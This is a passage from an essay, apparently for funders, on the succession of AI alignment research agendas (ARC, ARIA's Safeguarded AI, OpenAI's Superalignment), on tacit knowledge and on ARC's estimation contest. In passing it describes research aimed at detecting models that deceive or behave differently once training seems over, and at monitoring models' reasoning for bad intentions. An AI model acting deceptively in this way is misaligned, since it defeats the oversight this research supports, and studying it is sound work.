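Funders can replace some of what an employer provides. They can pay in smaller instalments, so that less money has been paid in advance if the researcher stops. They can also ask her to store her code and notes where a named colleague can reach them, and to agree in advance whether that colleague may apply to continue the work. The funder would still have to find a successor who understands the research, but these steps would make that easier.

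A researcher can also join an institution's project without becoming its employee. The Alignment Project allows a host institution to pay independent consultants as collaborators, and the host takes responsibility for them. The host handles the grant money and perhaps keeps copies of the consultant's work. But the consultant depends on a lead she may not have chosen, and if that lead moves to another university, the agreement that pays them both ends.

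## What happened when the leads of alignment agendas left

In 2024 Paul Christiano left the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he had founded in 2021, for a government institute. ARC continued its research for about two years without him in charge, and he returned to run it in summer 2026. A few months before his return, ARIA had replaced the founder of Safeguarded AI with his deputy. Both agendas survived, and their records give some idea of why.

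### ARC without Paul Christiano

ARC wants to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. At present, the only way to learn how often a language model solves a certain kind of maths problem is sampling, which means running it many times and counting. Sampling is bad at finding rare failures, because ten thousand runs will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million. ARC is looking for methods that calculate these rates from the network's arithmetic and are at least as accurate as sampling. If they worked on large models, researchers could predict whether a model would start giving false answers when its inputs suggested that training was over, and could change the training to prevent it. The plan requires that everything a network does has an explanation of this kind, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also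 requires that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not.

Jacob Hilton, who had worked at OpenAI, led this research while Christiano was away. Two yearly catalogues of the field give an outside view of the period: *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Both name some of the people working on each agenda, estimate the total number, and list recent work.

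| ARC's theoretical research | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers named | Hilton, Xu, Neyman, Matolcsi, Lecomte, Robinson | Hilton, Xu, Neyman, Lecomte, Robinson |
| Estimated full-time staff | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Papers and posts listed | 5 | 5 |
| Publicly announced funding | $1.7 million for 2023 and 2024 | Not collected |

ARC evidently didn't collapse, but the table could miss a large change, since a team that shrank from nine people to three would look the same in it. Christiano left during 2024, so the first column doesn't reliably show what ARC was like under his leadership either.

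The lists of work are more informative. One of the five items from 2025 is David Matolcsi's account of the obstacles facing ARC's agenda. He had left ARC by the time it publicised the account. In another, John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson test a mathematical conjecture at the centre of ARC's programme. The compilers name neither of them as an ARC researcher. By then people outside ARC understood the agenda well enough to criticise it and add to it, which makes it less dependent on any one person.

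ARC's own account is more positive. On ARC's blog, a researcher who first interned there in 2022 wrote that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen. That comparison includes about two years under Christiano, so if the researcher is right, ARC sped up after he left. But the researcher was judging their own colleagues' work, and outsiders would find the claim hard to check.

Hilton's team also went beyond Christiano's original plan. According to a later post, the agenda developed considerably over roughly fifteen months, largely because of what ARC calls the Matching Sampling Principle and similar ideas. The team found fairly general methods that are competitive with sampling on one family of mathematical problems, and ARC opened a public contest to improve its estimates for simple random networks. A funder who backs agendas hopes for a successor who can revise the plan like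 this.

However, Christiano was still somewhat involved with ARC, which credits him as a contributor to one piece of joint work, along with Wilson Wu, George Robinson, Mike Winer and Victor Lecomte. The order of the posts suggests that this work came out after the account of progress in 2025 and before his return. Neither catalogue names him among ARC's researchers, and the 2024 compilers list him at the US AI Safety Institute. He was probably an occasional collaborator, though the credit could be for the central idea or for a few conversations.

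ARC lost its director, but its researchers could still ask him for ideas. That access matters because when a leading biologist dies, his collaborators seem to suffer mainly from losing his ideas. ARC's two years without him as director are therefore better evidence that somebody else can run such an organisation than that its research can do without its founder.

### What ARC's funders did, and what Christiano's return adds

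The $1.7 million came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs money from private donors. Because the figure covers both 2023 and 2024, it doesn't show whether either funder hesitated when Christiano left. Arb Research stopped collecting funding figures in 2025. ARC still had staff that year, but it could have been paying them from earlier grants.

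A person-based grant to Christiano under the hypothetical award letter would have ended in 2024. The funder might have been content with that, because he had moved to the US institute, which was larger and had more direct influence on policy. The 2024 *Shallow review* put the institute's staff at 10 to 50 and its publicly announced funding at $10 million. But Hilton and his colleagues would have had to look for other money, and Christiano might have had no team to come back to.

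Hilton is staying at ARC as vice-president of research now that Christiano is executive director again. Christiano is hiring a chief of staff to take on everything except research direction, including much of the fundraising, which suggests he intends to set that direction himself. He has promised to make ARC's agenda his main focus for six months. He still works for the US government one day a week, and says he may go back to doing more advising later. A funder attracted by his return should therefore ask Hilton what ARC would do if Christiano left again.

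It is hard to tell from Christiano's return how the agenda fared in the two years before it. He might have come back because it was going well and he wanted to be part of it, or because he thought it needed him. He gives the first reason. He considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup if more conventional methods fail, and he thinks there is a 20% to 30% chance that they will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also thinks the AI safety community undervalues this sort of research.

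Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations automatically for models trained on real-world data before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Allowing for smaller benefits as well, he estimates that the next few years of ARC's work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. Christiano was recruiting staff for the project when he made these guesses, but he would probably have chosen a number higher than 10% if he had wanted to exaggerate.

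Christiano's more useful claim for a funder is that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to 12 months. If "significant" means half, a year without bad news would raise a 10% chance of success to about 18%, because half of the 90 failures in every hundred possibilities would be ruled out, leaving 10 successes among 55. That is a modest change, but most alignment funders can't expect to learn even that much in a year.

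Christiano has also described what failure would look like. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as the training process. It can't yet fully explain even very simple networks, and he would regard explaining a published set of them, one of which has just 432 parameters, as a huge milestone. A funder could use the same tests if Hilton were in charge. They would be less useful if only Christiano could judge whether an explanation was good enough, but ARC measures its methods against sampling.

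### A planned handover at Safeguarded AI

ARIA knew when it hired davidad that he would have to leave, because its directors serve fixed terms. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, worked under a similar limit at DARPA and says it made her more ambitious and decisive. ARIA argues that a director with a deadline will drop failing projects sooner, and that other organisations are wrong to assume that continuity produces progress. It offers no comparison with programmes that kept their directors, so its argument is more a reason to try fixed terms than evidence that they work.

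But fixed terms help with succession even if they don't make anyone bolder, because they give the funder time to prepare. In its current recruitment, ARIA planned to open applications in August 2026 for directors who would start nine months later, in May 2027. If the hypothetical nonprofit took that long to replace its interpretability lead, nearly half of the remaining twenty-one months would be gone before the successor began.

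Davidad seems to have chosen when to leave, although the standard term made his departure foreseeable. ARIA announced on Ammann's programme page that Davidad had decided to become a technical adviser, and he might have been eligible for an extension.

ARIA says that Ammann, who had been there from the start, had effectively been running the programme alongside davidad. Employers often say this about people they promote, but there is some independent evidence for it. More than a year before she took over, the 2024 *Shallow review* printed a technical note from her on its description of the agenda. In it, she said she usually thinks of the programme as defining which states of the world are safe or unsafe, rather than ranking every possible future. Someone who had only managed the contracts probably couldn't have written that note.

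ARIA has also filled the post she left. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who has researched formal verification and machine learning at Oxford, is now the programme's Science and Technology Lead. If Ammann leaves after a normal term, he could by then have years of experience with the programme and a working relationship with its teams, as she did in 2026.

The handover at ARIA was also easier because outside organisations do most of the research for Safeguarded AI, which has a £59 million budget but only a small core team. When davidad stepped down, the people building the mathematical tools stayed in their jobs under the same contracts. ARC had at most ten people working on its agenda, so losing one researcher, let alone the founder, could have removed a large share of the team.

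Funding continued under the new director. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. One aim is to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices. That is a large commitment for a director in her first year and suggests that ARIA trusts her judgement, but it doesn't show whether the research is going better or worse than it would have under davidad.

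A comparison of results before and after the handover wouldn't show that either, because the programme changed its plan at about the same time. Under the earlier plan, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of those supply chains. The new projects are about cybersecurity. If they produce more useful results, the reason might be Ammann, the change of subject or the improvement in AI models that prompted the change. Davidad had begun the change himself, so the new direction isn't entirely Ammann's.

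The change of plan also complicates ARIA's claim that it designs programmes to outlive their founders. Safeguarded AI has kept its name, budget and main goal of building tools for mathematical assurance, but it has dropped some of the uses davidad originally planned for those tools. ARIA gives its directors the freedom to make such changes and would probably count the result as a success. A donor who had paid for AI that manages electricity grids safely might feel that the agenda had ended even though the programme survived.

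### The team that OpenAI dissolved

A company can end an agenda much faster than a grant-maker can. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a human. Both left in 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI employed the researchers and paid for the work itself, so no outside funder had a contract requiring the company to find a new lead.

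It isn't clear that OpenAI's agenda ended because its leads left. Leike said that the company had failed to give the team the computing power it had publicly promised. If he was right, OpenAI's support may have weakened first and led them to leave. A replacement would have faced the same shortage. By contrast, ARC and ARIA both wanted the work to continue when their leads stepped aside.

People who follow the field disagreed about whether the agenda had ended. The 2024 *Shallow review* listed the team's name, but not the team itself, as inactive, and a reader asked why. One of the compilers answered that some of the work was continuing in another OpenAI team and elsewhere in the field. The reader hadn't seen anything new from OpenAI on building an automated alignment researcher. A year later, Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI, and listed Leike as the head of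 a team called Scalable Alignment at Anthropic.

One of the team's methods also spread without him. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, researchers use a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The 2024 compilers estimated that between 10 and 50 people were working on it, including some at Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. More papers followed in 2025. Other researchers could pick up the method because it needs only existing models and a published description of the experiment, whereas few organisations could have supplied the computing power for the team's larger goal.

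A funder that backed Leike personally would have seen his work continue at Anthropic, and one that cared about weak-to-strong generalisation would have seen that research continue in several places. A funder that wanted OpenAI to keep a dedicated team on the problem would have lost what it paid for. Keeping such a team may be the most important of these aims if the funder wants to influence how a particular company trains its models, but a grant to an outside researcher cannot secure it, whether the grant backs the person or the agenda.

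### Searching the yearly lists for agendas that ended

Cases like ARC are easy to find because the organisation still exists and writes about itself. One can look for agendas that disappeared by comparing the catalogues from different years. The 2023 edition covers the agendas its compilers knew of just before Christiano and the Superalignment leads moved. Later editions mark some of these as inactive or as having produced nothing public that year.

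| Agenda or group | What the compilers recorded | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|
| David Krueger's Cambridge laboratory | Inactive by 2024 | Krueger had a group at Mila, a research institute in Montreal |
| MIRI's work on the theory of agents | Inactive by 2024 | Some members continued elsewhere |
| Interactions between language models, at the Alignment of Complex Systems group | Four staff in 2023, inactive by 2024 | Jan Kulveit worked on how groups of agents combine into larger ones |
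| Anthropic's oversight of written reasoning | Active in 2023, no public output in 2024 | No move recorded |

Krueger's research seems to have moved with him from Cambridge to Mila, although his laboratory is the closest match to an agenda that vanished after its lead moved. The 2024 *Shallow review* lists two new papers from the group at Mila and describes its work as a mixture of subjects, including how models generalise and how AI safety might fail. A funder that had backed Krueger, as the Long-Term Future Fund had, would see little interruption. The move might have greatly disrupted the work of a Cambridge student partway through a doctorate, but the catalogues don't cover that.

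MIRI itself changed direction. It had become mainly a policy organisation by 2024, and some of its researchers left to pursue their interests elsewhere. Arb Research still lists work on the theory of agents in 2025 by Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, both formerly of MIRI. An agenda-based grant to MIRI would have protected the work only if the funder had been willing to insist on it against MIRI's leaders' wishes, or to move the money to the researchers.

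Kulveit's group dropped a subject while he was still leading the group. Its work on interactions between language models had about $300,000 in funding in 2023, but a year later Kulveit was working on more general theory. The entry for that work changed from active to inactive, just as it would have if he had left, so anyone who counted inactive entries as evidence of how departures affect research would count this one by mistake.

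The last row of the table shows that an idea can survive a quiet year. Anthropic's researchers had proposed getting a model to reason in plain language, so that people could check its reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The compilers found no public work under that heading in 2024. By 2025, Arb Research was listing papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on monitoring models' reasoning in much this way. The original group may have stopped or kept working privately, but the idea had become more popular.

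Before he left ARC, Christiano had already left behind an earlier agenda, iterated distillation and amplification. It was a plan to build a trustworthy AI step by step, using many copies of each version to help train the next. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to the 2023 catalogue, lists it among apparently dead ideas but notes two newer approaches that had taken over parts of it. Later researchers were therefore using some of his work, although nobody had formally succeeded him as lead.

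The same list includes debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human can judge the answer more easily. The compilers thought the work had continued under other names. Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, moved from Google DeepMind to AISI in Britain. By 2025 Arb Research had again given debate its own entry, which listed six recent papers and posts and researchers at both institutions. Irving wrote one paper with Jonah Brown-Cohen, whom the compilers list at Google DeepMind. The lead's move may even have helped the agenda, because a second institution began working on debate while Google DeepMind continued.

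None of these entries shows an agenda that clearly ended because its lead took another job. This offers little reassurance, because the catalogues are not a representative sample of alignment research. The 2023 edition covers only work that its compilers had heard of and that at least one person had recently done. A year later, the compilers described their test for inclusion as "vibes" and left out exploratory research that had no manifesto. They worked only from public information and spent about an hour on each entry.

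These choices exclude the agendas most likely to end when their lead leaves. A mathematician might work alone for two years, share her ideas with a few friends and then join an AI company. If she never wrote a manifesto, the compilers would not have listed her agenda, and the next edition would not show that it had ended. Listed agendas usually have papers, a website or several researchers, which make it easier for someone else to continue the work.

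Other features of the catalogues exaggerate the number of agendas that ended. Arb Research split some agendas and merged others in 2025, so a heading may be missing only because of the reorganisation. It also warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence that they don't matter. Entries for active agendas can also be wrong. AE Studio, a consultancy that does alignment research, complained that the three publications listed for it in 2025 had invented titles, although the links led to real work.

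The compilers also rarely give reasons. Gavin, one of the compilers of the 2023 edition, wrote that the active agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. Leads taking new jobs could explain some of that, as could failed ideas, new kinds of AI model and renamed agendas. To separate these explanations, someone would have to list the agendas active in a given year, then find out what happened to each lead and whether anyone was still using the work.

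### Why the survivors can mislead

ARC and Safeguarded AI shared three advantages. Each had an experienced insider ready to lead. The organisation held the money, so the founder's departure didn't cut off the team's funding. Both founders also remained available, Christiano as an occasional collaborator and davidad as an adviser. A funder could ask for all three before making a grant, and having a successor ready need not cost much if the likely candidate is already doing useful research.

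Studying only the agendas that survived losing their leads can greatly exaggerate how much an experienced insider helps. Suppose twenty agendas lost their leads, sixteen of them had such an insider, and only four survived, all from those sixteen. Every survivor would have had an insider, but so would twelve of the sixteen that failed. Someone who studied only the survivors might expect an agenda with an insider to be safe, when in this invented example three-quarters of such agendas would have failed. An insider would still help, since all four agendas without one would have failed.

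Leads also choose when to leave. Davidad could hand over to Ammann because she already knew the programme, and Christiano may have found it easier to take a government job because Hilton could run the research. If either had lacked a capable colleague, he might have stayed. So voluntary departures will tend to happen at agendas that can cope with them, and a funder that judges by those cases will be too optimistic about how an agenda would fare if its lead fell ill or quit after an argument. Economists avoided this problem by studying the sudden deaths of scientists, but alignment is too small and too young to offer many comparable cases.

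Organisations have little reason to publicise the failures. ARIA made a film about its handover, but a three-person nonprofit that closes after its founder leaves may not update its website. Its funders would usually know, because they stop receiving reports or get some of their money back. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the managers of the old Long-Term Future Fund could each check which past grants lost a lead and publish how many of those produced anything afterwards, without naming the grantees.

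## Whether successors can use what a researcher leaves behind

Ammann and Hilton took over agendas they had already worked on, and both could still ask the founder for advice. A successor without those advantages would have to start from whatever their predecessor had written or built. How useful that material is depends on what the successor needs to do with it.

### Four levels of legibility

Legibility has at least four levels, which the invented probing project can illustrate.

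| What an outsider can do | In the probing project |
|---|---|
| State the goal | Explain that the project tests whether probes can reveal a goal that a model hides |
| Judge progress | See that catching every planted goal means little if the researcher used the same wording to plant them all |
| Do the next step | Plant goals in new models in other ways, and run the probes on them |
| Choose a new step when the plan fails | Decide whether to fix the probes, look for hidden goals some other way, or give up |

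An outsider can learn a project's goal from a decent grant application, and from a good one, which results would count as failure. With the code and data, a competent engineer could probably carry out the next planned step. Choosing a different step if the plan fails is much harder. The successor would want to know why the lead researcher preferred probes to the alternatives, which alternatives she had tried without publishing, and how many negative results she would have accepted before giving up. She can't write all of this down in advance because she doesn't know which part of the plan will fail.

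An outsider needn't reach these levels in order. The engineer could build the new models perfectly well without knowing whether the results mattered.

Before anyone leaves, a funder could test how well others can understand an agenda. It could give the documents to a researcher outside the team, describe a hypothetical failure, and ask what she would do next. If the lead disagreed with her answer, she might still be right, but the lead's reasons would be worth adding to the documents.

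### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

The best-known evidence on tacit knowledge comes from a study of lasers by the British sociologist Harry Collins. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser, called the TEA laser, that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. Many other laboratories wanted one. The parts cost no more than about £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed people at the laboratories trying to copy the laser to trace how the technique spread. He chose this laser partly because success was easy to recognise.

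Collins later reported in *Changing Order* (1985) that no scientist managed to build the laser from written sources alone, published or not. Advice from a go-between who had never built one didn't work either.

In a *Q&A* with Physics Today, Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show that the length of the connecting wire mattered. Anyone working from it would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, but the wire would then be too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

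In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) calls one common form of this problem mismatched salience. The expert doesn't realise what the newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. They find out by watching each other work. In other cases the expert does something important without knowing it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing.

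The sapphire case in the title is more relevant to what to do when a plan seems to be failing. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly. The best measurement elsewhere was about eight times worse, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but the team still couldn't reproduce the measurement. It came close to the Russian figures in June 1999, during another week-long visit.

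The Glasgow team's leader told Collins that they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a reading once several runs agreed, but their visitor would make tiny changes for days before he believed a disappointing result. If the team had relied on the published papers, it might have concluded that the Russians were wrong.

Someone who takes over an alignment agenda faces a similar decision when an experiment fails, but can learn less from the result. A badly built laser doesn't work, so its builder knows that something is missing, whereas a successor who has misunderstood an alignment agenda may keep publishing respectable papers for years without realizing it.

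Collins's evidence comes from laboratory work, but much of the alignment research that is hardest to hand over is mathematical. He argues that all knowledge, however pure, is partly tacit. Someone who can solve equations knows when an *x* on one line means the same as an *x* on another, and no list of past examples would fully explain how to use the symbol in future. But he studied experimenters because their know-how is easier to observe, and he admitted that he didn't know how to study theorists in the same way. His claim is plausible for theoretical work, but the laser study doesn't test it there.

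### What ARC has written down

ARC offers a partial test, because several people have tried to explain its theoretical agenda. One of them, David Matolcsi, worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 and volunteered soon after joining to write public accounts of the plan. He kept putting it off because he couldn't describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, the colleagues who understood it best. He finished only after leaving. LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, an index of forum posts, dates his three posts to between 30 April and 2 May 2025.

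After fifteen months of full-time work on the agenda, Matolcsi didn't think he could state its goals as its leads understood them, though he had set himself a high standard. He could evidently still do the next step, since that was his job.

Matolcsi's posts helped outsiders judge ARC's progress because they identified the problems he thought most likely to make its research fail. One is that some of a neural network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because a man of that name became president, and ARC has to accept this as a fact about the world. But it can't simply accept "the model behaves well when asked", because that would also be true of a model that was only pretending. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts ARC could accept without explanation. He also thought that a program searching for explanations could waste time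 on unimportant facts, and that ARC had no method for directing it to the important ones. His colleagues usually gave their ambitious plans a 10% to 20% chance of success, and he gave them a much lower one.

Someone at ARC first replied that a more limited version of the agenda might avoid the problem of unexplainable facts. After thinking it over and talking to others, the same person agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use of ARC's methods could avoid the problem and that ARC should give it some attention sooner. Writing the plan down had improved it while most of the original team was still there.

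A successor relying on these posts a year later would have been badly out of date. After Christiano returned in 2026, he wrote that ARC now expected to explain all the purely computational facts about a model and to treat only facts about its data as given. Under this plan, ARC no longer thinks it needs a way to direct the search for explanations within the model. A successor who had spent the year on that problem would have been working on something the leads had dropped, though the leads could be wrong to drop it. In a reply, someone who appears to be Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was too far out of the loop to engage with it.

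*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* replaced these posts. ARC published it, and the author appears to be Mike Winer, a physicist who works with the organisation. He warns that much of what ARC now considers central is missing from both Matolcsi's posts and Hilton's 2024 overview. Winer speaks only for himself and is unusually frank about what ARC can't yet explain.

ARC has no actual definition of its most important word, "mechanistic." Winer tells readers that they won't fully understand it by the end of his account. The closest ARC comes to a definition is a rule never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

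He illustrates the rule by asking what share of the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, roughly a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Someone using sampling might check 1,000 numbers, find that 520 qualify and answer 52%. That breaks the rule because it assumes that the other numbers are like the thousand checked. A mechanistic method could start from a general argument that the answer should be about half, treat each number as independent of the rest, and correct only for the thousand it has checked, which would give about 50.000002%.

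The example is clear, but understanding it may not be enough to tell whether a new method for analysing language models is mechanistic. Winer and his colleagues seem to judge this partly by feel, as Collins would expect. ARC's case therefore gives some support to Collins's view of theoretical work, though "mechanistic" may also be hard to define simply because the theory is unfinished.

Winer divides the plan into five parts, and an outsider could do much more on some than on others. The right-hand column below is inferred from his descriptions.

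| Part of the plan | Its state, according to Winer | What an outsider could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the average behaviour of random networks | Methods that often beat sampling | The next step, if ARC chooses it |
| Find the structure that training adds to a network | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands | State the goal and judge progress on small examples |
| Cope with real-world data | Clear technical questions, but they need too much background to give to outsiders | State the goal |
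| Decide which behaviour to reward | The most neglected part; few people know both ARC's methods and the wider field | State the goal |
| Detect good results achieved for the wrong reasons | Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that any colleague can | State the hope |

Winer thinks ARC can easily divide the first part among academics. It could ask one to extend a method to the type of network used in language models, and another to try it on a problem from physics. But someone at ARC has to understand the whole plan well enough to choose those problems and use the answers.

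*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a statistical physicist's account of visiting ARC for two weeks at Winer's invitation. The physicist had known of ARC for years and found its early ideas philosophically sensible, but couldn't connect them to experiments on current models. After the visit, the physicist could explain in plain terms how ARC might show that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in 10<sup>30</sup> uses, a rate too low to confirm by sampling. If a catastrophe required three independent conditions, each with a probability below one in 10<sup>10</sup>, multiplying those probabilities would give that bound.

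ARC also gave the visitor small research problems suited to a physics background. So two weeks of contact and an earlier dinner with Winer were enough for a well-prepared newcomer to state the goal and start on a next step. The visitor doesn't claim to have chosen the problems or changed the agenda. ARC seems to think two weeks is too short to judge a recruit, since it normally has candidates spend ten weeks as visiting researchers before offering a permanent job.

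### Turning part of an agenda into a contest

ARC has also opened part of its agenda to outsiders. In May 2026 it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests.

The contest uses neural networks with random weights, which have not been trained to do anything useful. In the current round, each network takes in 1,024 numbers, passes them through 16 layers of arithmetic and produces another 1,024. A contestant writes a program that reads the network's weights and estimates the average value of each output when the inputs are random noise, using a limited amount of computation. AIcrowd compares the estimates with averages from a very large number of runs of the network. The score depends on the error, with a bonus for using less computation.

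The easy approach is sampling. ARC hopes contestants will find something better, but it lets them use any method because it wants whatever works best.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first main round tended to be variations of sampling. For the second round, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive.

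Someone with only the rules and the leaderboard might have concluded that ARC's approach had lost. The organisers decided instead to change the networks. This was reasonable, because ARC already knew that its methods worked best on wide networks and broke down in deep ones, and the contest is meant to improve those methods. But an organisation too attached to its own idea would have done the same. To tell the difference, a successor would need to understand the whole agenda, which they couldn't learn from the contest.

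A good score in the second round wouldn't show that ARC can make AI safe. A random network has learned nothing, so it has no hidden goal or deceptive habit to find. An average is a poor guide to rare failures, and real users' inputs aren't random noise. ARC describes random networks as a first step and hopes to adapt its methods to each stage of training, which it admits is hard even for tiny models. Since the rules allow sampling, a winning program might not advance ARC's approach.

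Other researchers also may not be able to use a method that scores well. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's AI-assisted survey, covers only published methods. One competitor looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a public explanation. The leaders published nothing, perhaps because explaining a method before the final round would help their rivals. Researchers other than the organisers can see the leaders' scores but not their code.

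The published entries are more encouraging. One contestant found that multiplying the output of a simple method by about 0.992 cut its error to roughly a third. This made it as accurate on these networks as a much more elaborate method, with about one five-hundredth of the computation. Nobody has worked out why the number is 0.992, and the census lists this among five open problems. Contestants have therefore taken useful next steps and proposed others, though always within a problem that ARC had defined.

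To get explanations as well as scores, ARC offers a separate prize for the method that most improves ARC's understanding, worth $10,000 in the first round and $20,000 in the second. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, a written explanation greatly improves an entry's chances, and ARC is less interested in methods that rely on sampling, carefully tuned constants or code that nobody can follow. A program can grade the estimates, but ARC awards this prize at its own discretion, so its researchers still have to decide which ideas matter.

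### Vanessa Kosoy's agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of AI and its alignment has no such contest to attract outsiders. But specialists had enough material to evaluate it, since the Long-Term Future Fund's referees were able to do so.

Kosoy no longer works on the agenda alone. ALTER, a nonprofit that deals mainly with AI policy, reports that she is continuing it with a research team called CoRAL. AISI/ARIA and Open Philanthropy are funding the team and her salary until about the end of 2027. ALTER still handles her salary and some of the administration, but says the research is now largely separate from its own.

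Funding a team alongside the lead may be the best way to prepare successors for an agenda like this. The members can watch Kosoy reject ideas and ask her why, the kind of contact Collins found necessary. But a team can extend a theory for years while its founder makes all the important decisions. ALTER's update doesn't say who chooses the problems, and the team's existence doesn't show that anyone besides Kosoy could.

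Before renewing the grant in 2027, the funders could ask whether a team member had started a line of work that Kosoy hadn't suggested, and whether anyone outside CoRAL had used its results. If neither had happened, they would still be paying mainly for her judgement, even if the grant agreement said otherwise.

### What legibility costs

Writing takes time away from research. In the worked example, it reduced the lead's output by a tenth, but ARC's experience suggests that the loss is hard to predict. Matolcsi worked on his account on and off for more than a year, and it was soon out of date. When an agenda changes quickly, researchers need to write new documents just when they are busiest.

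Documentation can also help while the lead is still there, a benefit the example left out. Matolcsi's posts changed the mind of someone still at ARC. Christiano also considers ARC's 2026 answers bolder and easier to prove wrong than its 2025 answers, which should help the team notice its mistakes.

Legibility can also draw researchers to problems that are easy to explain. Newcomers can start quickly on random networks, and a program can score the results. Winer calls the question of which behaviour to reward the most neglected part of the agenda, and hardly anyone at ARC has worked on it recently. This may be sensible, because ARC can't use a target for training until it has methods that work. Still, a funder that judged ARC by its publications and contest scores would encourage it to leave the difficult parts until later.

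Scoring also distracts contestants. The census estimates that the largest improvement to basic sampling in the first round, a factor of two, came from switching to a less precise number format, which the grading software counted as half as much computation. The best mathematical idea gave a factor of 1.73. Contestants also spent a good deal of effort measuring exactly what the software counted. The organisers have since tightened the rules on computation that the software doesn't count, but they can't stop people from studying the scoring system.

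Visits may be cheaper than documents for passing on the knowledge that is hardest to transfer. The Glasgow physicists needed about three weeks of shared work over a year. A funder could pay a departing lead to work with her successor for a few weeks, then to write for a month once the successor knew what to ask. The Alignment Project's current rules would make this difficult because they exclude training costs.

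### AI agents as successors

An AI agent might avoid some of these difficulties because it could read every file a lead had left, including those on failed experiments that a human successor would never have time to open. It could find details the lead left out of a paper for lack of space, but not those she never recorded, such as the length of a wire she had no reason to think important.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) reported that agents mitigated ten specified alignment failures. This is encouraging evidence that an agent can take the next step once someone has identified the problem. But a successor often has to work out what the problem is, or whether fixing it would advance the larger goal, and mitigating specified failures doesn't test those abilities.

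Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) came closer to testing it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave agents open-ended questions in two case studies. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. This suggests the agents were weak at judging progress or at choosing what to do next, though two cases are too few to tell which. The original researchers may also have favoured their own approach, and without a human newcomer for comparison, we can't tell whether a person starting from the same material would have done better.

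ARC's contest suits agents better, because they can use a program to see immediately whether a change helped. ARC encourages contestants to use language models and regards the contest partly as an experiment in what the models can do. One entrant, commenting on the census, said that AI tools had done most of the work, but thought that a better intuitive picture of the problem might have produced fresher ideas than telling the AI to try 200 existing ones. Another entrant recalled that one of the models had found no significant improvement on its own. These are only anecdotes, but they fit the two studies fairly well.

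An agent could also leave a human successor worse off. If it finds a better method through thousands of small adjustments, the people who own the code may not know why it works. In its prize guidelines, ARC tells contestants to disclose how they used language models and to label any model-generated explanations they haven't checked. A funder could put the same condition in a grant agreement, so that a later lead would know which parts of the work nobody had understood.

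## How funders have responded when grantees changed direction

An agenda can also end while its lead is still in charge, if she stops believing in it. The funder can accept the change and keep paying, renegotiate the grant around a new plan, or decline to renew it. A funder that sees the problem before its grantees do can also initiate a change of plan. The contract limits the funder's options but still leaves it a good deal of choice.

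### ARIA changes its own plan

ARIA changed its Safeguarded AI programme before applicants had begun the work it planned to fund. By November 2025 davidad expected ordinary frontier models to make the specialised AI systems in his plan largely unnecessary, and thought he would probably reject everyone who applied for the £18 million set aside to develop them.

It hadn't occurred to Davidad that he could stop the competition so close to the deadline, he told ARIA in an interview. He mentioned his doubts to Ammann and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Davidad quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

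Davidad based the decision on the progress of AI models, not on the applicants. Part of his evidence was recent models' results in tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. A better proposal would not have changed that evidence, so stopping early saved the applicants some wasted work. But some of them may have had good reasons to think general models would still lack an ability the programme needed, and davidad doesn't mention asking them.

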